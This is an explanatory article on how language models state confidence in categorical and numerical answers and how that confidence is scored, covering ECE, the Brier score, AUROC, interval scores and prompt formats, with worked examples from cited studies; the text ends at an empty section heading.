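# Asking language models how sure they are: stated confidence and self-probing on categorical and numerical questions

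## What it means for a language model to state its confidence

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its answers to questions tend to sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong. One way to identify answers that may be wrong is to also ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. The probability, or word standing for one, that the model writes in its reply is called stated (or verbalised) confidence.

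The question "Which country has the largest area: (A) Sudan, (B) Algeria, (C) Libya or (D) Chad?" is categorical because its answer comes from a finite set. A model might state its confidence by replying "B, 90%". The question "What is the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica?" is numerical. A model might reply "−89 °C, 80%", or it might give a range, usually called a prediction interval, such as "between −93 °C and −85 °C, with 90% confidence".

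A model can write "90%" after any answer, right or wrong. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model gave the wrong temperature in answer to the Antarctica question, then said it was "100% confident" when the user asked. One wrong answer is weak evidence, though. We need many answers to judge whether the percentages mean anything, and there are two separate things to look for.

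### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 45 in 100 of the answers it gives at 45% confidence should be correct (the 45% figure is from Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues' *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, 2025). In symbols, P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p for every p the model uses.

A calibrated model can still be inaccurate, and its confidence can be uninformative. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always states 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. It lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance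 that a randomly picked right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose three models each answer the same ten questions, and each gets seven right and three wrong.

| What the model states | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on all ten answers | 70% | 70% | Yes | 0.5 |
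| 99% on the seven right answers, 95% on the three wrong ones | 98% | 70% | No | 1.0 |
| 100% on five answers, all right; 40% on the other five, of which two are right | 70% | 70% | Yes | 0.86 |

The model in the middle row is badly overconfident, and yet anyone who noticed the pattern could throw out every error by rejecting whatever falls below 97%. The model in the top row never misleads anyone about its average, and it offers no way to choose which answers to check. (Ten answers are far too few to establish calibration in practice. They only make the arithmetic visible.)

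Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider discrimination the less useful of the two for deployment, since a user can't judge from a ranking how far to trust a given answer. That seems right for someone who reads a single reply, but discrimination is arguably more useful to someone who has past answers to learn from. They can replace the middle model's 99% and 95% with the accuracies they observed, whereas no relabelling can separate right answers from wrong ones if a model gives 70% for everything.

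A single confidence figure also doesn't show whether the model lacks knowledge or the outcome is partly random. Shorinwa and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2. It answered 6, but the digit is 5. More training could fix this lack of knowledge. Tomorrow's temperature is uncertain because the weather is partly random, and no amount of training data removes that randomness. The usual scores treat both kinds of uncertainty alike.

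### Where a confidence figure can come from

Asking is only one of three ways to get a number, and it competes with the other two throughout the research.

**Token probabilities.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, then picks one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has probability 0.68. Longer answers get lower products, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is 0.88 in this example. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so its probability can serve directly as the confidence.

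Token probabilities come directly from the distribution the model learned, without anyone having to ask the model how sure it is. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) counts this as a theoretical advantage over a self-report, which depends on the model's ability to describe its own uncertainty. The objection is that token probabilities apply to wordings rather than claims. If a model is certain that the first American president was Washington but splits its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", each wording gets a middling probability, and the model looks unsure of the claim when it isn't.

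Token probabilities are also not always available. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can read them all, but users of commercial models depend on the provider, and providers have been removing access. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, could still get probabilities for the chosen tokens from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support them, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude, lists the request for log probabilities as ignored and the field in the reply as always empty. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether the missing log probabilities were a bug. The reply was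 that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them.

Repeated sampling estimates a model's confidence from how often its answers agree. Because a model picks its tokens partly at random, the same question can produce different answers. If eight of ten replies agree, the estimated confidence is 80%. This method needs only ordinary access to the model, but it requires ten answers instead of one. Anthropic's compatibility interface can return only one reply per request, so ten samples require ten requests. With free-text answers, a person or another model must also decide which replies amount to the same answer.

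Any model that outputs text can be asked to state its confidence, and the statement adds only a few tokens to the reply, but it is less clear what the statement measures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that it depends both on whether the model has some internal signal that it may be wrong and on whether it puts that signal into words accurately. A poor result can come from either. Confidence expressed in words is also hard to interpret, since people use "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, according to studies that Ulmer and colleagues review. Researchers in this area therefore mostly prefer plain percentages.

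### How researchers began to ask

Ulmer and colleagues date the earliest papers on verbalised uncertainty in language models to 2022 and count 53 relevant ones since. In one of the first, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) worked with GPT-3, which OpenAI had not yet trained to hold a conversation. They did not expect it to state sensible probabilities unprompted, so they fine-tuned it, or trained it further on examples of the behaviour they wanted.

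They used a suite of 21 kinds of arithmetic task. For each sub-task, they measured how often GPT-3 answered correctly and attached that rate as a confidence label to every example of that type. If GPT-3 solved 30% of three-digit subtraction problems, each one went into the training data with GPT-3's answer and the label "30%". The training set had about 10,000 addition and subtraction examples, and the test used different arithmetic to see whether the skill would carry over.

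It carried over in part. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime below 208, stated confidence had a mean squared error (lower is better) of 0.220, against 0.374 for the token probability of the answer and 0.341 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, token probabilities did best (0.104), and stated confidence (0.155) did no better than a constant guess (0.153). The training labels were crude, as Lin and colleagues acknowledged, because each one covered a whole category of question. "10 × 10 = 100" would get a low confidence because two-digit multiplication was mostly hard for GPT-3. *ConfTuner* (2025), a later proposal for training models to state confidence, makes the same criticism. Still, the experiment showed that a model could learn to write down a probability that tracked its own errors to some degree, on problems unlike those it had trained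 on.

In the same year Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, approached the problem from the side of token probabilities. Working at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters, they found that the probabilities of the answer letters were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, provided that the prompt listed the options with their letters. They then turned open questions into multiple-choice ones. The procedure has three steps:

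1. Put the question to the model and take an answer.
2. Show the model the question again with that answer as a "proposed answer", and ask whether it is (A) True or (B) False.
3. Read off the probability that the model gives to (A).

They named this quantity P(True). It is a hybrid, since the researcher asks the model for a judgement but reads the number from the token probabilities, not the text. It worked poorly with no examples in the prompt, with typical values near 50%, but was reasonably calibrated with twenty solved examples. Models were worse at judging their own answers than answers people had written, perhaps because the mistakes a model makes are the ones it rates as plausible. Kadavath and colleagues also tried training a model to state in words, from 0% to 100%, how confidently it could answer a question. Early experiments showed no major gain and they put the idea aside, though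 they thought it worth returning to.

It came back because developers changed how they trained models. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and the training penalty is lowest when its probabilities match real frequencies. If a passage continues one way 70% of the time, the best prediction is 0.7, so calibration is close to being the training goal. Chat models then go through further training, in which people rate replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). This stage doesn't reward matching frequencies. If one answer earns the most reward, the best policy is to give it every time, so the model learns to concentrate its probability on that answer.

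OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the pretrained model was highly calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions and that post-training reduced this calibration significantly. Kadavath and colleagues could largely restore calibration in their own RLHF model by flattening its probabilities with one fixed adjustment, a "temperature" of 2.5, which would turn 99% on a two-way choice into about 86%. This suggests that training had exaggerated the model's confidence more than it had changed which answers the model was more confident in. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning, the step in which a model learns to follow requests from written examples, caused most of the miscalibration, and that human-feedback training afterwards added little. The models that people actually used had distorted token probabilities, which their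 makers often did not release.

Asking the model was the obvious alternative, but it was not guaranteed to work, because a written percentage is also text shaped by the same training. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Just Ask for Calibration*, without fine-tuning, on ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and the open model Llama-2-70B-Chat. They used about 1,000 questions from each of three sets, covering trivia, school science and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, and often halved the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

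Whether the error halves depends on how the model is asked. When ChatGPT gave a single guess with a probability, its error fell from 0.140 to 0.068 on trivia, but only from 0.256 to 0.234 on science and from 0.451 to 0.389 on TruthfulQA. When it had to list four guesses with a probability for each, the error fell by more than half on all three, to 0.054, 0.065 and 0.203. GPT-4 showed much the same pattern, while the gains for Llama-2 were less consistent. Discrimination hardly changed on the trivia questions. Because the commercial models did not reveal their token probabilities, Tian and colleagues estimated them for the baseline by drawing ten samples and counting how many agreed. For those models, then, asking did better than repeated sampling with ten draws, on short questions of factual recall. The study left open whether the same holds for reasoning and arithmetic.

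### Choices, numbers and mixed data

Most of this early work scored answers as right or wrong, even when the answers were numbers. This works for arithmetic because each problem has only one correct answer. 952 − 55 is 897, so the answer in "897, 61%" can be marked right or wrong, just like the answer in "B, 61%".

For a numerical estimate, by contrast, a confidence percentage has no definite meaning until someone specifies how close the estimate must be to count as correct. Suppose a model answers the Antarctica question with "−89 °C, 80%", when the record is −89.2 °C. If only the exact figure counts, the answer is wrong, and the honest confidence for nearly any estimate is close to zero, however much the model has learned about the subject. Similarly, nobody gets a city's population right to the last inhabitant, but an answer that is off by 1% is still a good one.

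A questioner can ask about confidence in a numerical estimate in two ways. The first is to set a tolerance ("how likely is it that your figure is within 5% of the truth?"), so that the estimate is either right or wrong. The second is to fix the probability and ask for a range, such as lower and upper bounds that will contain the true value 90% of the time. The second way provides more information, because the width of the range expresses the model's uncertainty. A model with good information about Antarctica can give a range two degrees wide, while one with poor information should give a range of thirty. Lin and colleagues noted that words could in principle express a continuous distribution, though they tested only single probabilities.

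In a multiple-choice question, the model's uncertainty is spread over only a few listed options, so one percentage describes most of it. For example, "B, 90%" leaves 10% for A, C and D together.

Many practical jobs involve both kinds of answer. Someone who uses a model to fill in a table of countries may want to know whether each is landlocked (yes or no), which continent it is in (a choice from a list), and its population and average rainfall (estimates). Mixed data here means any table or set of questions that combines categorical and numerical answers. If the instruction is just to "add your confidence", the model gives a percentage in every column, but for population and rainfall it isn't clear what the percentages refer to. If the model instead gives a probability for each choice and a 90% range for each estimate, someone can check every entry, and the same standard of calibration applies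 throughout. Nine in ten of the choices stated at 90% should be correct, and nine in ten of the 90% ranges should contain the true value.

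## Scoring stated confidence on categorical and numerical answers

To check whether 90% of the claims made with 90% confidence are correct, you need many claims at exactly that level. Models rarely provide enough, because they might state 95% confidence on one answer, 80% on the next and 60% on a third. Researchers therefore use scores that combine claims at different confidence levels into one number. Several of these scores can be excellent even when the stated confidence is useless.

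### Calibration error and its bins

The most common score is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the N answers into bins by stated confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and find the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin. Then average the gaps, weighting each by n, the number of answers in its bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (n / N) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

One model in the earlier table stated 99% on seven right answers and 95% on three wrong ones. With ten bins, all ten answers fall in the top bin, where mean confidence is 97.8% and accuracy is 70%, so the ECE is 0.278. A model underconfident by the same amount would get the same ECE. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence.

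ECE depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose a model states 82% on ten answers and gets all ten right, then states 88% on ten others and gets seven right. If the bins are ten points wide, all twenty answers fall in the same bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. If the bins are five points wide, each group has a gap of 18 points and the ECE is 0.18. *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) describes question-answering systems that looked calibrated because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancelled out.

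Narrow bins can instead make well-calibrated confidence look miscalibrated. An answer stated at 70% confidence that is alone in its bin adds a gap of 0.3 if it is right and 0.7 if it is wrong, even if 70% was the right confidence to state.

The problem is worse for language models because their percentages bunch together. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the same GPT-5.2 answers and percentages gave an ECE of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.095 with fifteen and 0.102 with twenty. Ten bins that held equal numbers of answers gave an ECE of 0.051.

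There are several partial fixes:

- Michael and colleagues add an eleventh bin for claims of exactly 100%.
- *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, a method that keeps adding bins for as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.
- *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses SmoothECE, which replaces bins with a smooth curve.

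When a model uses only fifteen or twenty distinct confidence values, the simplest choice is arguably to give each value its own bin and distrust the results for rarely used values.

ECE's other weakness is that a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy scores zero, whatever the bins. An honest and informative model can even score worse than a constant. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in ten groups of ten, and its true chance of being right is 5% in the first group, 15% in the second, and so on up to 95%. If it states exactly these chances, its ECE will still average about 0.10, because results in groups of ten vary by luck. If it states 50% every time, its ECE will average about 0.03, because the luck mostly cancels out over one bin of 100. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that always stating the average beats stating the true chances in this way on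 every previously known calibration measure.

The trick is also hard to spot, because a paper that reports only accuracy and ECE would not reveal it. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out that someone could replace a system's confidence with a constant, leave its answers unchanged, and go undetected in such a paper. Several widely cited papers reported little else. The same thing can happen without any intent to deceive. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model to be better calibrated, and its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. The model had shifted its stated confidence among a few values it used often, without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.

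### The Brier score and AUROC

The Brier score needs no bins. Write c for the stated confidence and z for the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong):

Brier score = average of (c − z)²

An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and always stating 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score, where lower is better, is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by stating the probability it assigns to being right. Suppose the true chance of being right is 70%. Stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while stating 0.9 gives 0.25 and stating 1 gives 0.30. For a true chance p and a stated confidence c, the expected score is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is lowest at c = p. In the 100-question example, the honest model has an expected Brier score of 0.17 and the constant one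 0.25, so the score ranks them correctly.

The Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination, but a formula from weather forecasting separates them:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

If each distinct confidence value has its own bin, miscalibration is the weighted average of the squared gap between each bin's confidence and accuracy. Resolution is the weighted average of the squared gap between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is high when accuracy differs a lot between bins. Here are the three models from the earlier table, each with seven right answers out of ten.

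| What the model states | ECE | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on all ten answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 99% on the seven right answers, 95% on the three wrong ones | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 1.0 |
| 100% on five answers, all right; 40% on the other five, of which two are right | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Unlike ECE, the Brier score distinguishes the top model from the bottom one. But it ranks the middle model last, even though that model's confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

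Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a case where the less useful of two confidence measures had the better ECE but the worse Brier score. They compared recalibrated stated confidence with agreement among ten samples on 842 questions, of which small Qwen2.5 models got 28% right. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.033 against 0.068) because it stayed near the average accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question type, it never went above 50%. Agreement among samples had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

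The Brier score depends heavily on how hard the questions are. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% scores 0.05, much better than the bottom model in the table, even though its stated confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. So Brier scores are only comparable between models that answered the same questions with similar accuracy.

The score also rewards accurate confidence but not correct answers. A model that deliberately picked a wrong option and stated 0% would score a perfect zero. Wang and colleagues describe a training reward that prevents this by giving one point for a right answer and then subtracting the squared error. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so choosing the likeliest answer maximizes it.

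AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

The bottom model in the table has 7 right answers and 3 wrong ones, which makes 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. In 15 pairs, the right answer has 100% confidence and the wrong one has 40%. In the other 6, both have 40%, and each tie counts as half. The score is (15 + 3)/21, or 0.86.

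AUROC depends only on the order of the percentages, so it would be the same if that model divided them all by ten. It also depends on the mix of questions. If a test combines trivial questions with nearly impossible ones, a model can get a high AUROC just by stating higher confidence on the trivial ones. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), which compares English with African languages, addresses this by computing AUROC within each of ten difficulty bands and averaging the results.

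### Coarse confidence values

Bunched percentages distort other scores besides ECE. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, a study from Amazon, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had the open model Qwen3-32B label 872 film reviews from the sentiment dataset SST-2 as positive or negative and state its confidence in each label from 0 to 100. The model used eight distinct confidence values, and it gave exactly 95% in more than half of its replies.

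Someone who wants to discard doubtful labels then has few confidence thresholds to choose from. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next available threshold rejected 39.7% and left the rest 98.7% accurate. A user who needed 98% accuracy therefore had to discard another 16.1% of the labels, even though the first threshold was only 0.1 points short.

Researchers often summarise this trade-off by plotting accuracy against the share of answers rejected and measuring the area under this accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC). With few thresholds, the curve has few points, and the area depends on how they are joined. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between points, while stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy flat until the next threshold. By convention, accuracy is 100% once everything has been rejected. So a model that states 70% on everything and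 is right 70% of the time has only two points. Its area is 0.70 with stepwise interpolation and 0.85 with linear interpolation, which adds intermediate accuracies that no threshold produces.

Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five methods on four classification datasets with Qwen3-32B. Consistency sampling is repeated sampling, here with four answers per question.

| Method | Area, linear | Area, stepwise | Change in rank |
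|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency sampling | 0.808 | 0.683 | 1st to 5th |
| One stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 2nd to 4th |
| Two guesses, each with a stated confidence | 0.757 | 0.731 | 3rd to 2nd |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 | 0.734 | 4th to 1st |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 | 5th to 3rd |

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, consistency sampling also fell from first to last, this time among four methods, because token probabilities were not available.

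Merdjanovska and colleagues call stepwise interpolation the correct choice. It is arguably a little harsh in the middle of the curve, since a user could reject a random half of the tied answers and land between two thresholds. But it is right at the far end, where only the answers with the highest confidence remain. Rejecting some of these at random doesn't raise accuracy, so the straight line up to 100% shows an improvement that doesn't exist.

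Their remedy for the bunching uses information that a written percentage throws away. When a model writes "95", it has a probability for each digit it could have written in each position. The method multiplies each possible digit by its probability and adds up the results:

confidence = sum of 10 × d × P(tens digit is d) + sum of d × P(units digit is d)

Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The tens contribute 72 + 16 = 88 and the units 4.5, so the confidence is 92.5% instead of the 95% given by the most likely digits. This calculation is approximate because it treats the two digits as independent. It also can't handle a third digit, so it would need changing for a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 100 in 68% of Dai and Wang's tests.

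On SST-2, the number of distinct confidence values rose from 8 to 630, and a user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of labels instead of 39.7%. The stepwise area averaged 0.736 over the four datasets, about the same as averaging four stated confidences, at a quarter of the cost. Calibration barely changed, with ECE going from 0.235 to 0.234, and AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. The method gives users finer thresholds, but it requires token probabilities, which commercial providers have been withdrawing.

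### Coverage and the interval score

For a numerical answer with a lower bound l, an upper bound u and a true value y, the most basic check is coverage:

coverage = intervals with l ≤ y ≤ u / all intervals

With only twenty 90% intervals, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically miss 90% coverage by six or seven points by chance. Coverage is also easy to inflate, because an interval from minus infinity to infinity always contains the truth. Rewarding coverage of exactly 90% doesn't fix this, since a model could give nine infinite intervals and one so narrow that it is almost certain to miss.

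The interval score, also known as the Winkler score, adds a charge for width. If the nominal level is 1 − α, so that α is 0.1 for a 90% interval, then:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × distance by which y falls outside the interval

Lower scores are better. A 90% interval of 40 to 60 scores 20, its width, if the truth is 55. If the truth is 70, it falls 10 outside the interval, and that distance is multiplied by 2/0.1 = 20, so the score is 20 + 20 × 10 = 220. For a 99% interval the multiplier would be 200, because misses should be much rarer at that level.

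The multiplier makes the score proper. Raising the upper bound by one unit always adds 1 to the score, and it subtracts 20 whenever the truth lies above the bound. These effects balance when the truth has a 1 in 20 chance of lying above the bound. The same reasoning applies to the lower bound. A model therefore does best by leaving a 5% chance on each side, which means reporting its true 90% interval. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommend also reporting the width and the penalties separately, to show whether a forecaster did badly because its intervals were too wide or because they missed the truth.

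The interval score is in the units of the answer, so questions with large numerical answers can dominate an average across questions. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to 0.7 for a country's literacy rate and 4 to 6 million for its population, and both intervals contain the truth. The scores are then the interval widths, 0.2 and 2,000,000, so the average is about a million and the literacy rate has almost no effect on it. Restating the population in millions would change the average to 1.1.

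Taking logarithms of the bounds and the truth before scoring solves this. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, a test of numerical forecasting, average the result over all questions as the mean log interval score:

log interval score = (ln u − ln l) + (2/α) × distance by which ln y falls outside the interval from ln l to ln u

The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the units cancel. The literacy interval now scores ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 and the population interval scores ln(6/4) = 0.41. If the population were really 8 million, the penalty would be 20 × ln(8/6) = 5.75 and the total score would be 6.16. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, get much the same effect by asking for answers as powers of ten and scoring the exponents.

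The log form changes both the scale and what counts as a good answer. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) shows that the log form approximately measures relative error, so a 10% error is penalised about equally for a village and a country. Applying it to European COVID-19 forecasts considerably changed the average rankings of the forecasting models. Neither ranking is wrong, since someone allocating hospital beds may well care more about absolute errors.

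Logarithms also don't exist for zero or negative numbers. The usual workaround is to add a small constant to every value. Bosse and colleagues added 1 to their case counts, and they think this matters little for values more than about five times the constant. But in a table that also contains fractions, adding 1 lowers the score of the literacy interval from 0.34 to 0.13. The Antarctic temperature of −89 °C has no logarithm unless it is converted to kelvin, and an interval of eight degrees then scores 0.04. That looks precise only because absolute zero is so far away, so temperatures are better scored separately, in degrees.

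The logarithm has to be applied to the forecasts and the true values before scoring. Taking the logarithm of finished scores makes the scoring rule improper, and in a simulation by Bosse and colleagues it made overconfident forecasts score best.

### Combining the two kinds of answer

Suppose a model answers six categorical and four numerical questions. For each numerical one it gives a 90% interval and also, for use below, a single estimate with the probability that the estimate is within 5% of the truth. (The replies are invented.)

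| Question | Reply | Truth | Right, or inside? | Estimate, and chance of being within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Bolivia landlocked? | Yes, 95% | Yes | Yes | |
| Which continent is Suriname in? | South America, 95% | South America | Yes | |
| Which city is Australia's capital? | Canberra, 90% | Canberra | Yes | |
| Is Algeria or Sudan larger? | Algeria, 80% | Algeria | Yes | |
| Does Ecuador border Brazil? | Yes, 80% | No | No | |
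| Which Nordic capital is furthest north? | Helsinki, 60% | Reykjavik | No | |
| Share of Earth's surface under water | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.71 | Yes | 0.70, 90% |
| Member states of the United Nations | 185 to 200 | 193 | Yes | 195, 90% |
| Height of Kilimanjaro (m) | 5,700 to 6,000 | 5,895 | Yes | 5,850, 80% |
| Diameter of the Sun (km) | 1.1 to 1.3 million | 1.39 million | No | 1.2 million, 60% |

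The six choices have 83% mean confidence, 67% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.176. The four intervals have 75% coverage. Their plain interval scores are 0.1, 15, 300 and 2,000,000, so the average depends almost entirely on the interval for the Sun. Their log scores are 0.14, 0.08, 0.05 and 1.51, with a mean of 0.44.

Reporting the two scores separately loses nothing about either kind of answer, but if a second model had better choices and worse intervals, the scores wouldn't show which model was better overall. Averaging 0.176 and 0.44 would make the result depend on the base of the logarithm. In base 10 the second figure would be 0.19, and the intervals would count for less than half as much. A weighted sum of two proper scores is still proper, but the weights are a judgement about how much each kind of answer matters. A common way to avoid choosing weights by hand is to divide each score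 by that of a reference model. Bosse and colleagues note that this is technically improper, though practitioners consider it largely harmless.

Each interval can count as a claim, stated at 90% confidence, that the true value lies inside it. Together with the categorical answers, this gives ten claims, and every score for categorical answers applies to them. Seven are true, mean confidence is 86%, and the Brier score is 0.190. Five of the claims are stated at 90%, one about a capital and four about numbers, and four of those five are true.

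This is a fair way to check whether a model's 90% means the same thing in every column, but a bad way to rank models, because the model sets the width of its own intervals. An interval of zero to a trillion kilometres for the Sun's diameter would have improved its Brier score from 0.190 to 0.110, and it could widen the other three intervals in the same way without penalty. Training a model on this score would push it towards ever wider intervals, even without deliberate cheating. The conversion also ignores the size of a miss, so an upper bound of 1.3 million counts the same as one of 1.3 thousand. Since all four intervals have the same 90% confidence, confidence can't help identify the one that failed.

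**A fixed tolerance.** The questioner sets the tolerance at 5%, as in the last column of the table. Michael and colleagues use this format in LifeEval, where a model guesses a person's age at death and states the probability of being within a given number of years. The first three estimates in the table are within 5% of the truth. The estimate of the Sun's diameter is 14% out, so it counts as wrong, but the model's stated confidence in it was only 60%. Over all ten questions, mean confidence is 82%, accuracy is 70%, the Brier score is 0.148 and the AUROC is 0.95. Unlike the 90% intervals, the stated probabilities show that the model was less sure about the Sun.

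Because the questioner fixes the tolerance in advance, a model can't improve its score by widening it. The model could still exploit the score by giving an absurd estimate at 0% confidence, as with categorical answers, so accuracy should be reported alongside the score. The tolerance must also be part of the claim, not added afterwards by the scorer. Bracher and colleagues give the example of FluSight, a US influenza forecasting challenge, which for some years used an improper score that gave credit for all the probability a forecast placed near the true value.

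This approach measures confidence at only one tolerance. The reply "1.2 million, 60%" leaves a 40% chance of being more than 5% out, which could mean 6% out or wrong by a factor of a hundred. The results also depend on the chosen tolerance. The estimate of the Sun's diameter would count as right at 15%, and the estimates for water and the United Nations would both count as wrong at 1%. A 5% tolerance doesn't suit every column, since it would accept any answer within 98 years for the year of the first Moon landing.

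A table therefore needs a tolerance for each column, in units that matter to its users. Asking about several tolerances per estimate recovers some of the lost detail, and LifeEval uses four, from 1 year to 20 years. However, this makes the replies longer and allows a new kind of error, in which a model may state a higher probability for a narrow range than for a wider one that contains it.

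## Asking for an answer and a confidence together

Asking for the confidence in the same prompt as the answer takes the least compute of any way to get a stated confidence, because the model replies only once. The prompt can ask for a percentage, a word, several guesses with a probability each, a distribution over all possible answers, or a range of probabilities. The choice of form can halve the calibration error on the same questions.

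### A percentage beside the answer

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) compared five prompts on GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open-weight models Vicuna 13B and LLaMA 2 70B. Their eight datasets cover school arithmetic (GSM8K and SVAMP), counting objects, working out dates, common sense (StrategyQA and a set of sports questions), professional law and business ethics. The plain prompt asked for only the number on questions with numerical answers, and only the option letter on multiple-choice questions. They marked both kinds of answer only as right or wrong.

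The five prompts were:

- a plain prompt, which asks for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 and forbids any explanation
- a chain-of-thought prompt, which has the model reason step by step first
- a multi-step prompt, which asks for a confidence in each reasoning step and multiplies them together
- a top-K prompt, which asks for the K best guesses with a probability for each
- self-probing, which shows the question and answer in a separate session and asks how likely the answer is to be correct

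The plain prompt defines confidence as "how likely you think your answer is true". In one of the arithmetic questions, a robe needs two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white fibre, and the model must give the total number of bolts. The sample reply is "3, 85%".

That reply is typical. Most of the percentages fell between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, and wrong answers got much the same figures as right ones. These are the averages over the eight datasets:

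| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

For the three models with the lowest AUROCs, stated confidence was almost no help in identifying wrong answers. GPT-4 did better on both measures, but a user who checked only its low-confidence answers would still have missed many of its errors.

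These numbers are now dated, and part of the miscalibration came from not letting the models explain their answers. GPT-3.5 got only 28% of the GSM8K problems right when it couldn't write out its working, but its confidence stayed in the usual range, which gave an ECE of 0.66. GPT-4's confidence was also much too high on GSM8K, where it had its worst ECE (0.31). But it also had its best AUROC there (0.81), meaning its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than on any other dataset.

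Telling a model to be cautious doesn't fix this. Xiong and colleagues added "You are a cautious GPT" or "You are a confident GPT" to the start of a step-by-step prompt for GPT-3.5. The cautious version had an ECE of 0.281 and an AUROC of 0.595, while the confident version had an ECE of 0.274 and an AUROC of 0.568.

### Words instead of percentages

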